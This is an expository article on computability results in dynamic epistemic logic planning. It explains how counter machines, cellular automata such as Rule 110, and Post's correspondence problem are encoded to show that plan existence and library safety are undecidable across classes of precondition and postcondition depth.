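The epistemic state stores each of the three numbers as a row of worlds attached to the actual world. S5 makes this harder, since links run in both directions and no world is without links, so a row has no obvious front or end. Aucher and Bolander's solution is to build the row from groups of three worlds, with n + 1 groups for the number n. All the worlds in a row share a fact p, which identifies the row, and a further fact r is true only at the first world of each group. For the number 1, with agents 0 and 1, the row is

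{p, r} –1– {p} –0– {p} –1– {p, r} –1– {p} –0– {p}

where the labels on the dashes show whose links join the neighbours. Agent 1's links also join the third world directly to the fifth, because two links in a row imply a direct one. The last world is now the only one in the row where agent 1 knows that r is false. A precondition can therefore pick it out, and others can pick out the worlds just before it by their links to it.

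To subtract one, an action copies every world in the row except the last three. To add one, an action copies every world except the last and makes four more copies of worlds in the final group. One replaces the deleted world, and the other three form a new group. The two agents' alternating links keep the copies in a row.

The precondition of each action's marked event tests the line number. A line with a conditional jump has two actions, one that also requires the counter to be zero, meaning that its row has only one group, and one that requires it to be nonzero. In any state that encodes a configuration, only the action for the machine's next step is applicable. The planner therefore never has a choice of actions, and once the machine halts, no action is applicable.

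Testing for the line number takes a deep formula because the line number is stored as the length of a row, and the formula has to follow that row to its end. Under Aucher and Bolander's definitions, the test for line k has modal depth 2k + 3, which is 11 for line 4 and 203 for line 100. The construction uses no postconditions, but its formulas need knowledge about knowledge to a depth that grows with the program. According to Bolander, this handling of the instruction counter is why the 2013 proof needs preconditions of arbitrary depth.

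In their slides for the paper, Aucher and Bolander trace the problem to actions that may strengthen an agent's beliefs but only push the agent's ignorance to a deeper level. The generals' messages do this too, but their action library can only lengthen the chain. A library that can also shorten the chain and test its length can carry out computations.

Aucher and Bolander state a second version of the theorem for one agent in S4, a logic of knowledge in which links need not run in both directions. An S4 agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, but an S4 agent that doesn't know something may be unaware of that. Plan existence is decidable for one agent in S5, so the problem becomes undecidable only with a second agent or this weaker kind of self-knowledge.

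Aucher and Bolander also applied their theorem to verification. Dynamic epistemic logic has a language that can express "after every finite sequence of actions from this library, φ is false". If φ is the forbidden goal, this formula states that the library is safe. Model checking, which means evaluating a formula in a given state, is a finite computation for ordinary epistemic formulas. The theorem implies that no algorithm can do it in general for formulas that quantify over all finite sequences of actions. Aucher and Bolander's models take the viewpoint of an observer who knows the actual world, but they note that the results also hold if the planner is one of the uncertain agents.

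### Two levels of knowledge are enough

Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber then limited the depth of the preconditions. In *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning* (2016), they proved that plan existence remains undecidable with preconditions of depth at most 2 and no postconditions. Bolander and colleagues describe the main parts of the construction, which has one agent and no conditions on the links.

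With one agent, K needs no subscript. The formula K̂φ abbreviates ¬K¬φ and means "the agent considers φ possible". It is true at a world with a link to some world where φ is true. The symbol ⊥ stands for a formula that is always false. K⊥ is true only at a dead end, a world with no links, because the agent there has ruled out every world. K̂K⊥ is true at a world with a link to a dead end, and it has depth 2.

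No facts are true at the actual world, which serves as the root of the structure. The root has links to three zones.

The *program-counter zone* has one world for each line of the program. In the world for line ℓ, the fact a_ℓ is true, and the world links to itself. If ℓ is the current line, its world also links to a dead end where a_ℓ is true. This zone replaces the long row of the 2013 proof. Because the line number no longer depends on a length, a formula of fixed depth can recognise it.

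Each counter i has its own zone. The root links to the zone's first world, where p_i is true. This world links to itself and to a marker world where q_i is true. If the counter holds n, a chain of n more p_i worlds follows the first, each linking to the next, and the last has no outgoing links. The first world is thus the only one in the chain where p_i ∧ K̂q_i is true.

Every action has a marked event that copies the root, plus events for the zones. To move from line ℓ to line ℓ′, the action treats the program-counter zone as follows:

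- For line ℓ, there is one event with the precondition a_ℓ ∧ K̂K⊥. The line's world meets it, but the dead end attached to it does not. The new state keeps the world and loses the dead end, so ℓ is no longer the current line.
- For line ℓ′, there are two events, both with the precondition a_ℓ′. The first has links to itself and to the second, and the second has no links. The world for ℓ′ therefore gives two copies. The first has a link to the second because the original had a link to itself, and the second is a dead end. Line ℓ′ is now current.
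- For every other line, one event copies whatever is there.

The action for adding one to a counter uses the same method to insert a world into the chain. Two events apply to the chain's first world, producing two copies of it. Only one of these events is linked to the event for the marker world, so only its copy keeps the link to the marker and remains first in the chain. The other copy becomes an ordinary chain world after it, linked to whatever previously followed the first world. The marker is needed because the same facts hold in both copies, so later actions can only distinguish them by their links.

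Bolander and colleagues draw the actions for jumps and additions but not for conditional lines, which can be built with the same devices. An action shortens a chain by copying the chain's first world and every later world that is not a dead end, which removes the last world. A counter is above zero when the first world of its chain has a link to a p_i world without a marker. The formula K̂(p_i ∧ ¬K̂q_i), of modal depth 2, expresses this condition. A conditional line becomes two actions. One requires the formula to be false at the chain's first world and jumps. The other requires it to be true there, shortens the chain and continues with the next line.

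In the 2013 proof, an action taken out of turn is inapplicable. Doing the same here would require too much modal depth, because the formula that states at the root that line ℓ is current, K̂(a_ℓ ∧ K̂K⊥), has depth 3. The 2016 construction instead puts the test in the event for the line's world, where it needs only depth 2, so every action is applicable in every state. If the planner applies the action for line ℓ when ℓ is not current, the world for line ℓ fails the test and the update deletes it. No later action can restore it, because actions only copy existing worlds and never change their facts. Choosing the wrong branch of a conditional line likewise deletes the first world of the counter's chain, which disconnects the whole chain from the root.

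The goal formula must then exclude damaged states. The formula printed by Bolander and colleagues requires the root to link to a world for every line. This is already true in the initial state, so the goal also needs the condition K̂(a_N ∧ K̂K⊥), which means that the halting line N is current. If conditional lines are built as above, the goal must also require the first world of each counter's chain to be present. A modal depth of 3 is allowed here because the depth limit applies only to preconditions.

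It is hard to say that an agent in this model knows anything, because at a dead end it considers no world possible. Every statement of the form Kφ is then true there, even when φ is a contradiction. The 2016 theorem therefore shows how shallow the preconditions can be in the general formalism, which covers flawed belief as well as knowledge. For agents that satisfy the S5 principles, the relevant results are the 2011 ones, which use actions that change facts, and the 2013 ones, which use deep preconditions.

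### A program that halts and one that does not

A five-line program shows the 2016 encoding at work:

- 0: add one to counter 1
- 1: add one to counter 1
- 2: if counter 1 is zero, go to line 4; otherwise subtract one
- 3: go to line 2
- 4: halt

The program raises counter 1 to two, lowers it back to zero, then halts. Counter 2 stays at zero throughout. The library has five actions, one each for lines 0, 1 and 3 and two for line 2. The language has nine facts: a_0 to a_4, p_1, q_1, p_2 and q_2. The initial state has eleven worlds: the root, five line worlds, the dead end attached to line 0, and two worlds for each counter.

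| Actions so far | Latest action | Current line | Counter 1 | Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | Line 0, add | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | Line 1, add | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | Line 2, subtract | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | Line 3, jump | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | Line 2, subtract | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 6 | Line 3, jump | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 7 | Line 2, jump on zero | 4 | 0 | 11 |

After the seventh action, line 4 is current and every line world is still present, so the forbidden goal is true and the library is unsafe.

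A planner might try to reach line 4 faster by starting with the "jump on zero" action for line 2. The action is applicable, and its test succeeds because counter 1 is zero in the initial state. The world for line 4 then receives a dead end, which makes line 4 current after a single action. But line 2 was not current, so the update deletes its world. The goal requires a world for line 2, so it is false and stays false after any further actions. Without that requirement, every program whose halting line is the target of some jump or follows another line could appear to halt at once.

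All five actions are always applicable, so there are 5^7 = 78,125 sequences of seven actions, and exactly one of them reaches the forbidden goal. None of the 19,531 shorter sequences, including the empty one, reaches it. No longer sequence does either, because any action after the machine has halted is out of turn. A checker that tries sequences in order of length finds the violation quickly.

If line 3 is changed to "go to line 0", only one of the five actions changes, and the first three steps of the run stay the same. At the fourth step the machine returns to line 0 with counter 1 at one instead of zero. It then adds two, subtracts one and returns to line 0 with the counter at two. The counter grows by one every four steps, so after 4,000 actions it is at 1,000 and the epistemic state has 1,011 worlds. The machine never halts, so the library is safe.

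A short argument shows that the goal is unreachable, although a search would never finish because each new counter value gives a state that is not bisimilar to any earlier one. The machine reaches line 2 only after executing lines 0 and 1, which add two to the counter, so the counter is never zero there and the machine never jumps to line 4. Any action taken out of order deletes a world that the goal requires, so no other sequence can reach the goal either.

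## One fixed library and one fixed forbidden goal

In *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning*, Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber constructed one action library and one forbidden goal for which no algorithm can decide whether the library is safe from a given initial state. The construction uses two agents with S5 links and six facts. Someone who has to vet a single library may therefore be unable to find a method that separates its safe initial states from its unsafe ones, however long they study it. The proofs of 2011, 2013 and 2016 did not establish this, because they use a different library for each machine.

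The proof relies on a universal Turing machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and simulates it, so its own instructions never change. When this machine is encoded as an action library, the library and the goal stay the same for every program, because the program goes into the initial epistemic state. In 1967 Minsky described a universal machine with four symbols and seven internal states. Bolander and Andersen's encoding would turn it into at most 56 actions, since it has at most one instruction for each of the 28 combinations of symbol and internal state, and each instruction needs two versions. Lê Cong and colleagues needed far fewer actions because they started from a cellular automaton instead. Achilleos proved that the problem is also undecidable when the initial state and the goal stay the same and only the library varies.

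### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton consists of an endless row of cells, each containing one symbol from a finite alphabet. All cells change at the same time. A cell's new symbol depends on its own old symbol and those of its left and right neighbours, and the rule is the same for every cell. Rule 110 is a well-known example with two symbols:

| Left, own and right symbol | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
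|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its name from the bottom row, which is the number 110 in binary.

A product update applies the same events to all worlds at once, and a world's new facts can depend on its current facts and on what the agents consider possible there. A cellular automaton similarly applies one rule to every cell at every step, so a single action is enough to encode it. Encoding a Turing machine takes an action for each instruction, because the machine does different things at different steps.

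The proof needs a universal automaton that can start with finitely many non-blank cells. Its rule must leave a blank cell blank if both neighbours are blank. Smith proved in 1968 that an automaton of this kind with m + 2n symbols can simulate any Turing machine with m symbols and n internal states. Minsky's universal machine has 4 symbols and 7 states, so 4 + 2 × 7 = 18 symbols are enough to simulate it. A certain pattern of symbols in the row indicates that the simulated machine has halted. No algorithm can decide from the starting symbols whether this pattern will ever appear.

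### Cells as possible worlds

The epistemic state has one world for each cell in a finite stretch of the row that includes all the non-blank cells. The worlds are numbered from −n to n, where n is odd, and world 0 is the actual world. As on Bolander and Andersen's tape, the two agents' links alternate. Agent a cannot tell world 0 from world 1, b cannot tell 1 from 2, a cannot tell 2 from 3, and so on in both directions. Such lines of worlds also occur in ordinary puzzles, such as the one in which Anne and Bill hold consecutive numbers.

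Five facts record the symbol in each cell, since four facts have only 16 combinations and the automaton has 18 symbols. The sixth fact, ♥, is true at the even-numbered worlds and shows which way the links run. At a ♥ world, a considers the right neighbour possible and b considers the left neighbour possible. At the other worlds, these directions are reversed. The Turing machine encoding needed a direction marker only at the head's square, but here the neighbours of every cell must be identified at every step.

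A postcondition can then read a neighbour's symbol through an agent's knowledge. Suppose there are only two symbols, 0 and 1, and a single fact p is true where the symbol is 1. As before, K̂_a φ means that a considers φ possible. The readings are as follows:

| World | Left neighbour contains 1 | Right neighbour contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ♥ is true | K̂_b(¬♥ ∧ p) | K̂_a(¬♥ ∧ p) |
| ♥ is false | K̂_a(♥ ∧ p) | K̂_b(♥ ∧ p) |

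Each formula has to mention ♥ because in S5 the agents also consider the present world possible. Without ♥, K̂_a p would be true at every world that contains 1, whatever the neighbour contains. The automaton's rule determines the new value of p from the left reading, p itself and the right reading. The same method works with 18 symbols, but reads five facts from each neighbour instead of one.

The action that carries out a step, F, has seven events, which form a line of their own:

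e−3 –b– e−2 –a– e−1 –b– e0 –a– e1 –b– e2 –a– e3

| Events | Where they can occur | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| e0, the marked event | Every world except the two tips | Replaces the symbol according to the rule |
| e−1, e−2, e−3 | The left tip | Make three blank copies of it; e−2 also makes ♥ true |
| e1, e2, e3 | The right tip | Make three blank copies of it; e2 also makes ♥ true |

Preconditions of depth 1 are enough to pick out the tips. Agent a knows that ♥ is false only at the left tip, which has no ♥ and where a's only link leads back to the tip itself. At the right tip, b knows this instead. At every other world, both agents consider a ♥ world possible.

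The three copies of a tip form a chain because the tip has links to itself and the events have alternating links. One copy takes the old tip's place and the other two extend the line, so each step adds two worlds at each end. Because each end grows by two worlds rather than one, the new tips again have no ♥, and the same action works at the next step.

The encoding also requires the two outermost worlds at each end to be blank. The old tip can then stay blank, because the rule would leave it blank anyway. Its inner neighbour may receive a new symbol, but the two added worlds restore the blank margin. Symbols spread by at most one cell per step, so they never reach the end of the line.

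### One step of Rule 110

Bolander and colleagues illustrate the encoding with the configuration 0011100, which they display in Hintikka's World, an online program that can simulate cellular automata through epistemic actions. With Rule 110, the symbol 0 serves as the blank, and the state has seven worlds, from −3 to 3:

{ } –b– {♥} –a– {p} –b– {♥, p} –a– {p} –b– {♥} –a– { }

The actual world is the one in the middle. Event e0 applies to the five inner worlds and computes their new symbols:

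| World | Left symbol | Own symbol | Right symbol | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (♥) | 0, read through b | 0 | 1, read through a | 1 |
| −1 | 0, read through a | 1 | 1, read through b | 1 |
| 0 (♥) | 1, read through b | 1 | 1, read through a | 0 |
| 1 | 1, read through a | 1 | 0, read through b | 1 |
| 2 (♥) | 1, read through b | 0 | 0, read through a | 0 |

World 1 shows why the readings need ♥. Its right neighbour, world 2, contains 0, and b cannot tell the two worlds apart. K̂_b p is true at world 1 because world 1 itself contains 1, so a postcondition that used this formula would read the three symbols as 111 and write 0. The correct reading, K̂_b(♥ ∧ p), is false because the only ♥ world that b considers possible there is world 2, so the postcondition reads 110 and writes 1.

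The seven worlds and seven events make 49 pairs, of which 11 satisfy the preconditions: five from the inner worlds and three from each tip. The new state is

{ } –b– {♥} –a– { } –b– {♥, p} –a– {p} –b– {♥} –a– {p} –b– {♥} –a– { } –b– {♥} –a– { }

The middle seven worlds contain 0110100, as Rule 110 requires, with two new blank worlds on each side. Applying F again gives 15 worlds, of which five in a row contain 1 and the rest contain 0.

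### One action or three

The 2018 abstract gives the result for a library of one action, while the 2020 restatement by Bolander and colleagues gives it for a library of three. Both numbers are correct because the two versions allow different goal formulas.

The halting pattern, like the head on Bolander and Andersen's tape, may be too far from the actual world for a fixed formula built from K operators to detect. The one-action version solves this by adding a common-knowledge operator to the language. Its forbidden goal is "it is not common knowledge that the pattern is absent", which is true as soon as the pattern starts at any world on the line. F is then the only action in the library, so the planner can choose only how many times to use it.

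The language in the 2020 paper has no such operator, so its version adds two actions that shift all the symbols one cell to the right or left. The planner can use them to bring the pattern to the actual world. These actions already appear near the end of the 2018 paper. They have the same seven events as F, but e0 copies a neighbour's symbol instead of applying the automaton's rule. They also lengthen the line by two worlds at each end, so no symbol is lost.

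Suppose that the forbidden pattern in the Rule 110 example is 101, starting at the actual world. World 0 always satisfies ♥, so the goal formula is

p ∧ K̂_a(¬♥ ∧ ¬p ∧ K̂_b(♥ ∧ p)).

This formula has depth 2. After one use of F, the cells contain 0110100, and the pattern 101 starts at world −1, so the goal is still false. A right shift moves the pattern to world 0 and makes the goal true, so the plan "F, then right shift" is a violation. If the goal could use common knowledge, F alone would be a violation.

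With three actions, the planner can mix steps and shifts in any order, so the proof has to show that mixing them cannot produce the pattern unless the automaton also produces it. Lê Cong and colleagues prove that shifting and then applying F gives the same state as applying F and then shifting, because the automaton's rule is the same for every cell. Any plan can therefore be rearranged so that all uses of F come first. The shifts after them only move symbols along the line, so the goal is reachable exactly when the automaton produces the pattern.

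Bolander and Andersen's third agent, who cannot tell any of the worlds apart, would also remove the need for common knowledge. One action would then be enough, but the library would involve three agents.

The library is more complex than its small number of actions suggests. The postconditions of F have to encode the rule of the 18-symbol automaton for all 18³ = 5,832 combinations of three symbols. The preconditions and postconditions still have a modal depth of only 1.

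### Infinite starting states

Rule 110 needs only the facts p and ♥, fewer than an automaton with 18 symbols needs. However, Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal uses rows in which one block of symbols repeats forever to the left of the data and another repeats forever to the right. An epistemic state that encodes such a row has infinitely many worlds.

Lê Cong and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. The states are infinite but have finite descriptions, given by simple programs called finite automata that recognise the names of the worlds, the linked pairs of worlds, and the worlds where each fact is true. The line has no tips and does not need to grow, so an action with a single event can carry out each step of Rule 110.

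Plan existence is decidable for finite initial states if every action has only one event, because such actions never add worlds. For the infinite initial states, it is undecidable even with one fixed action of this kind and two facts. The goal is also fixed, and is reached when the pattern 01101001101000 appears somewhere on the line. The paper describes this result as surprising, since moving from finite structures to infinite ones with such descriptions usually preserves decidability.

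### Approving a library for all starting states

Suppose a reviewer has to approve the finite-state library before knowing where anyone will use it. Some starts already contain the forbidden pattern, so the library cannot be safe from every start. The reviewer therefore needs a test that separates safe starts from unsafe ones, but no program can classify every start correctly.

A test can still approve some of the safe starts. For example, it could approve every line whose cells are all blank, because such a line stays blank. But any program that never approves an unsafe start must fail to approve infinitely many safe ones, just as a formal system leaves the safety of infinitely many libraries unproved. The reviewer also can't fix a search depth in advance, because no limit computed from the number of worlds in the initial state is enough for every start.

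In classical planning, a single review can cover every starting state. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, found that if the actions are fixed and involve only plain facts, deciding whether a plan exists takes constant time. A fixed library mentions a fixed number of facts, so for a given goal the reviewer can compute the answer for every state once and look it up afterwards. With many facts, however, the table would be far too large to compute in practice.

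This changes when actions contain variables, as in "move block x onto block y". The same library then applies to any number of blocks, so there are infinitely many starting states and no finite table covers them. But each starting state has finitely many blocks, and the actions cannot create more, so a search from any starting state ends. Erol and colleagues showed that the problem is in PSPACE for every fixed library of this kind.

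They also considered languages with function symbols, which can keep building new names from old ones, such as "the successor of the successor of 0". Plan existence is then only semi-decidable, even for fixed actions. Undecidability with a fixed library can therefore arise in classical planning, even without reasoning about knowledge, once states can grow without limit from a single start.

The 2018 theorem does not show that any particular start is impossible to check, and a short proof may settle whether a library is safe from a given start. One example is the library that contains only F for Rule 110, with the start 0011100 and the forbidden goal "the cell to the right of the actual world contains 0". At the start, that cell contains 1 and all the cells to its right contain 0. Under Rule 110, a 1 with a 0 on its right stays 1, since both 010 and 110 give 1. A 0 with a 0 on its right stays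 0, since both 000 and 100 give 0. The cell therefore always contains 1, so the library is safe from this start. A search through the states would never end, because every use of F adds four worlds.

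## How little knowledge an action's conditions need to mention

The encodings described so far differ in how much knowledge their conditions mention. The generals' messages test and change only plain facts. The universal cellular automaton uses formulas of depth 1 in both preconditions and postconditions. The 2016 counter machine uses preconditions of depth 2 and changes no facts. Bolander and colleagues classified planning tasks by these depths to find out where undecidability begins.

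### Two numbers for each class

In their classification, a planning task belongs to the class *T(m, n)* if its preconditions have modal depth at most m and its postconditions have modal depth at most n, where n = −1 means there are no postconditions. The classification does not limit the goal formula or the number of agents. The generals' task is in T(0, 0), because its preconditions are about the decision and the messenger, and its postconditions only make facts true or false. Anne and Bill's number puzzle is in T(1, −1), because "I know your number" has depth 1 and announcing it changes no facts.

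The table gives the answer to the question "is plan existence decidable?" for every class.

| | No postconditions | Postconditions of depth 0 | Postconditions of depth 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preconditions of depth 0** | T(0, −1): decidable | T(0, 0): decidable | T(0, 1) and up: undecidable |
| **Preconditions of depth 1** | T(1, −1): open in 2020, undecidable since 2026 | T(1, 0): undecidable | Undecidable |
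| **Preconditions of depth 2 or more** | T(2, −1) and up: undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Each class contains the classes above it and to its left. If a class is undecidable, so is every class that contains it, and if a class is decidable, so is every class inside it. A few proofs therefore settle the whole table. T(1, 0) is undecidable by the 2011 Turing machine encoding, T(2, −1) by the 2016 counter machine proof, and T(0, 1) by a translation between classes.

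### Storing knowledge in facts

Bolander and colleagues proved that an efficient program can translate any planning task, whatever its depths, into a task in T(0, 1) that has a solution exactly when the original does. The translation adds facts that record whether each formula about knowledge is true, so the preconditions can test these facts instead of the formulas.

Suppose that general a may order the attack only if a knows that b knows of it. The precondition of this action is K_a K_b d, which has depth 2. The translation replaces the action with four others:

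1. The first sets a flag that blocks every other action until the sequence is complete.
2. The second sets a new fact x to the value of K_b d at every world.
3. The third sets a new fact y to the value of K_a x at every world.
4. The fourth is a copy of the original action with y in place of K_a K_b d. It also clears the flag and the new facts.

Each of the first three actions has a single event that can occur at any world once its turn has come, so it leaves the worlds and links as they were. In the state s2, after the second message, the recorded values are as follows:

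| World in the chain | True before recording | x records K_b d | y records K_a x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (actual) | d, m_a | True | True |
| Second | d | True | False |
| Third | d | False | False |
| Fourth | Nothing | False | False |

The fact y is true at the actual world, so the attack order is applicable in s2, as intended. If the planner starts the sequence in s1, where K_a K_b d is false, y is false at the actual world, so the fourth action is inapplicable. The flag still blocks every other action, so the planner is stuck. The new goal formula requires that no sequence is in progress, so a half-finished sequence cannot count as a solution.

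Deeper formulas need more recording steps, but each step adds only one K operator to facts that earlier steps recorded, so no postcondition needs a depth greater than 1. An action whose deepest formula has depth k becomes k + 2 actions.

A second translation moves formulas about knowledge from postconditions to preconditions. An action can record K_b d in x without a postcondition about knowledge by using two events. One has the precondition K_b d and makes x true, and the other has the precondition ¬K_b d and makes x false. Exactly one of them can occur at each world. No agent can tell the two events apart, so all the old links remain. The library needs two versions of this action, one for each choice of marked event, and only the version that fits the actual world is applicable. Applying this translation after the first one puts any task in T(1, 0).

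Both T(1, 0) and T(0, 1) are therefore as hard as epistemic planning in general. Limiting conditions to depth 1 doesn't make safety checks easier if actions can change facts, because a library of actions can test deeper conditions over several steps. The translations don't cover T(1, −1), since the translated actions need postconditions to record anything.

### Guessing the values and announcing that they are right

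The actions that change facts can also be separate from those that test knowledge. A *public announcement*, such as Anne's statement that she does not know Bill's number, only deletes the worlds where the announced formula is false. Plan existence is decidable for libraries that contain only public announcements, and for libraries whose conditions involve only facts. Bolander and colleagues proved that it is undecidable when libraries can contain both kinds of action, even if the announcements have depth 1.

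Every task in T(1, 0) can be translated into a task of this mixed kind. A fact-only action cannot compute whether K_b d is true, but it can make one copy of each world for each possible answer. An announcement then deletes the copies with wrong answers.

State s1 has three worlds, whose true facts are {d, m_b}, {d} and none. The first action makes two copies of each world, one where a new fact x is true and one where it is false. No agent can tell the copies apart, so K_b d has the same value in both as in the original world. The second action is the public announcement "x is true exactly when K_b d is true". It keeps the copy of the first world where x is true and the copies of the other two where x is false, and removes the other three copies. Now x has the same value as K_b d in every remaining world, so a third action can perform the original action with x as its precondition. If the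 planner marks a copy with the wrong value of x as the actual world, the announcement is false there, so it cannot be applied.

The planner must not skip the announcement, and this is hard to enforce because an announcement cannot set a flag to record that it has happened. The solution is to add an agent, c. The guessing action also creates flagged worlds that c considers possible. The announcement is applicable only if c considers a flagged world possible, and it deletes all the flagged worlds, so the planner can't make it twice in a row. If the planner skips it, the flagged worlds remain and the third action marks them as "lost". The goal requires that c considers no lost world possible, and no later sequence of actions can restore that condition.

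A program can check a library that contains only announcements or one that contains only fact-based actions. If the two are merged, the combined library may fall outside every class that a program is known to be able to check.

Bolander and colleagues concluded that epistemic planning is hard when epistemic states can grow and events can also have complex conditions. Actions with simple conditions that mention only facts can make states grow without limit, whereas announcements only shrink the state, even when their conditions are complex.

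### The open case

By 2020, T(1, −1) was the only class whose decidability was still open. Its actions cannot change facts, so the methods above do not work. A precondition of depth 1 depends only on the facts at a world and at the worlds directly linked to it. The class covers agents who only exchange information, under conditions no more complicated than "a knows p". Bolander and colleagues had hints that the method that decides T(0, 0) would not extend to it, but no proof either way.

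In April 2026, Achilleos proved that T(1, −1) is undecidable. The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem (1946), which is to decide whether a given set of tiles can be lined up so that the top and bottom rows spell the same thing. That problem is known to be undecidable.

Consider these three kinds of tile:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

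Any match must begin with tile 1, because the two strings on each of the other tiles start with different symbols. The bottom row is then ahead by 01, so the next top string must start with 01, and only tile 3 fits. The rows are now 1011 and 10111, so either tile 1 or tile 2 can follow. Tile 2 gives 101110 and 1011100, and another tile 3 makes both rows 101110011. This makes 1, 3, 2, 3 a match, and there is no shorter one.

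### Worlds that supply the symbols

The simplest version of the proof has one agent and no conditions on the links. Its epistemic state has two branches of worlds, one for each row. A plan lays tiles by adding worlds to the ends of both branches, then removes matching symbols until both are empty.

Since no action can write a symbol, the symbols must be present at the start. Each branch has a *supply* of two worlds, one with the symbol 0 and one with the symbol 1, each linked to itself and to the other. Laying a tile copies the supply worlds it needs and leaves the supply in place for the next tile.

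The initial state has twelve worlds. They are the actual world, called the root, a starting world for each branch, the four supply worlds and five markers. Each marker is a dead end where a single fact is true, and a link to it gives information about the world from which the link comes:

| Marker | What a link to it indicates |
|---|---|
| "empty" | At the root: no tile has been laid yet |
| "stage one" | At the root: the planner may still lay tiles |
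| "end" | At a branch world outside the supply: the next tile goes here |
| "supply" | The world belongs to the supply |
| "intact" | No removal has gone wrong at this world |

The action for tile 1 has a marked event that copies the root if the root has a link to "stage one". Other events copy the existing branches and the supplies. The top string, 1, adds one more event, which can occur only at the top supply world with the symbol 1. The bottom string, 101, adds three, which can occur at the bottom supply worlds with the symbols 1, 0 and 1 respectively. The bottom supply world with the symbol 1 therefore produces three copies that matter, two that become symbols in the row and one that remains in the supply.

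The links between the events put the new worlds in order. The old last world of the branch gets a link to the first new symbol, each new symbol to the next, and the last new symbol to the supply. The old last world loses its link to "end", and the new last world has one. All the new symbols must also lose their link to the "supply" marker. In Achilleos's printed definition, one event copies both the supply worlds and this marker, which would leave the last new symbol linked to the marker. Giving the marker its own event, linked only from the supply's event, corrects this.

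### Removing the symbols again

A single-event action ends tile-laying. It deletes both supplies and every marker except "intact". It applies only if the root has a link to "stage one" and none to "empty", so the planner must lay at least one tile first.

Two further actions remove symbols, one for 0 and one for 1. The last world of a branch, its *tail*, is the one with no link to a world that contains a symbol. The action "remove 1" treats the worlds as follows:

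- If a tail contains 1, no event can occur there, so the update deletes it.
- If a tail does not contain 1, an event without outgoing links copies it. The copy has no link to "intact" and counts as damaged.
- Damaged worlds remain damaged, whatever symbol they contain.
- Every other world in the branches stays as it was.

The goal formula requires the "empty" marker to be gone and every world linked from the root to be an undamaged tail. This is true only when both branches have shrunk to their starting worlds with no wrong removals. The formula has depth 2, which is allowed for a goal.

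The library has six actions for the three tiles above, and the following plan reaches the goal. The last column gives the number of worlds in the smallest bisimilar version of each state.

| Action | Top branch | Bottom branch | Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty | Empty | 12 |
| Lay tile 1 | 1 | 101 | 15 |
| Lay tile 3 | 1011 | 10111 | 20 |
| Lay tile 2 | 101110 | 1011100 | 24 |
| Lay tile 3 | 101110011 | 101110011 | 29 |
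| End the laying | 101110011 | 101110011 | 22 |
| Remove 1, twice | 1011100 | 1011100 | 18 |
| Remove 0, twice | 10111 | 10111 | 14 |
| Remove 1, three times | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Remove 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Remove 1 | Empty | Empty | 4 |

The plan has 14 actions. If its goal is the forbidden one, the library is unsafe.

Suppose the planner stops laying tiles one step too early, when the rows are 101110 and 1011100. Both end in 0, so it can remove one 0 from each, leaving 10111 and 101110. Now "remove 1" would damage the bottom branch, and "remove 0" would damage the top one. A damaged world can never disappear, so its branch can never become empty and undamaged.

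For any set of tiles, a plan that reaches the goal must lay tiles, stop laying them once, and then remove the same symbols from both branches until nothing is left. This is possible only if the two rows were identical. Conversely, every match gives such a plan, so the library is safe exactly when the tiles have no match.

### Why depth 1 is enough

Every condition in this construction concerns either a world's own facts or its direct links. For example, a world is at the end of a row during the first stage if it has a link to "end" and none to "supply". The formula for this condition has depth 1, and the markers provide all other information in the same way.

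The difficulty is that such information can change in only one direction. Achilleos proves that if φ is about plain facts and Kφ is true, then Kφ stays true after every action without postconditions. This is because each world the agent considers possible after the action is a copy of one it considered possible before, with the same facts. A world's copies can therefore lose a link to a marker but never regain it.

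This makes it hard to encode a counter machine, which returns to the same program line many times. If a link to a marker showed which line was current, a line that lost its link could never become current again. The 2016 construction avoids this by creating new dead ends and detecting them with a formula of depth 2.

Post's problem doesn't require any lost link to be regained. The root loses its link to "stage one" once, after which no tile can be laid. A world loses its link to "end" when the row continues past it, and becomes the tail of a branch by losing its link to a symbol. The plan can still be arbitrarily long because the supply can produce any number of new worlds, each of which goes through these changes once.

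### Which agents the proof covers

In the single-agent version, as in the 2016 construction, the agent may consider no world possible. Achilleos calls this case unlikely to be realistic, so he adapts the proof to agents who satisfy the usual principles of knowledge.

With two or more agents, the problem is undecidable even under S5. The two agents' links alternate along each branch, as in the generals' chain, and a separator follows each symbol to keep the alternation regular. Each world gets its own copies of the markers, because under S5 two worlds linked to the same marker by the same agent would also be linked to each other. The construction also adds an action that removes the separator. The example then has seven actions and a plan of 23 steps, because the planner has to remove nine separators from each branch as well as nine symbols.

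For one agent, the outcome depends on the conditions on the links:

| Agents | Conditions on the links | Plan existence in T(1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | Undecidable |
| One | Each world links to itself, links run both ways, or both | Undecidable |
| One | Each world links to itself, two links in a row imply a direct one, or both | Undecidable |
| One | Any two worlds linked from the same world link to each other, as in S5 | NP-complete |
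| Two or more | Any of these, including S5 | Undecidable |

The second row needs two different separators because its links run both ways, and a single separator would not show which direction leads to the end. In the third row, if the supply came after the laid symbols, everything reachable from the supply would also be directly linked from those symbols, so conditions could not tell the two apart. Achilleos therefore puts the supply first. He defines the states and tile-laying actions for these two rows and says that the rest of the proof proceeds as before.

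The exception is a single agent with *negative introspection*, who knows what it does not know. Aucher and Bolander had already shown that planning without postconditions is decidable for a single S5 agent, and for a single agent with full introspection who may have false beliefs. For such agents, every formula, however deeply nested, is equivalent to one of depth at most 1. With finitely many facts, formulas can therefore distinguish only finitely many states.

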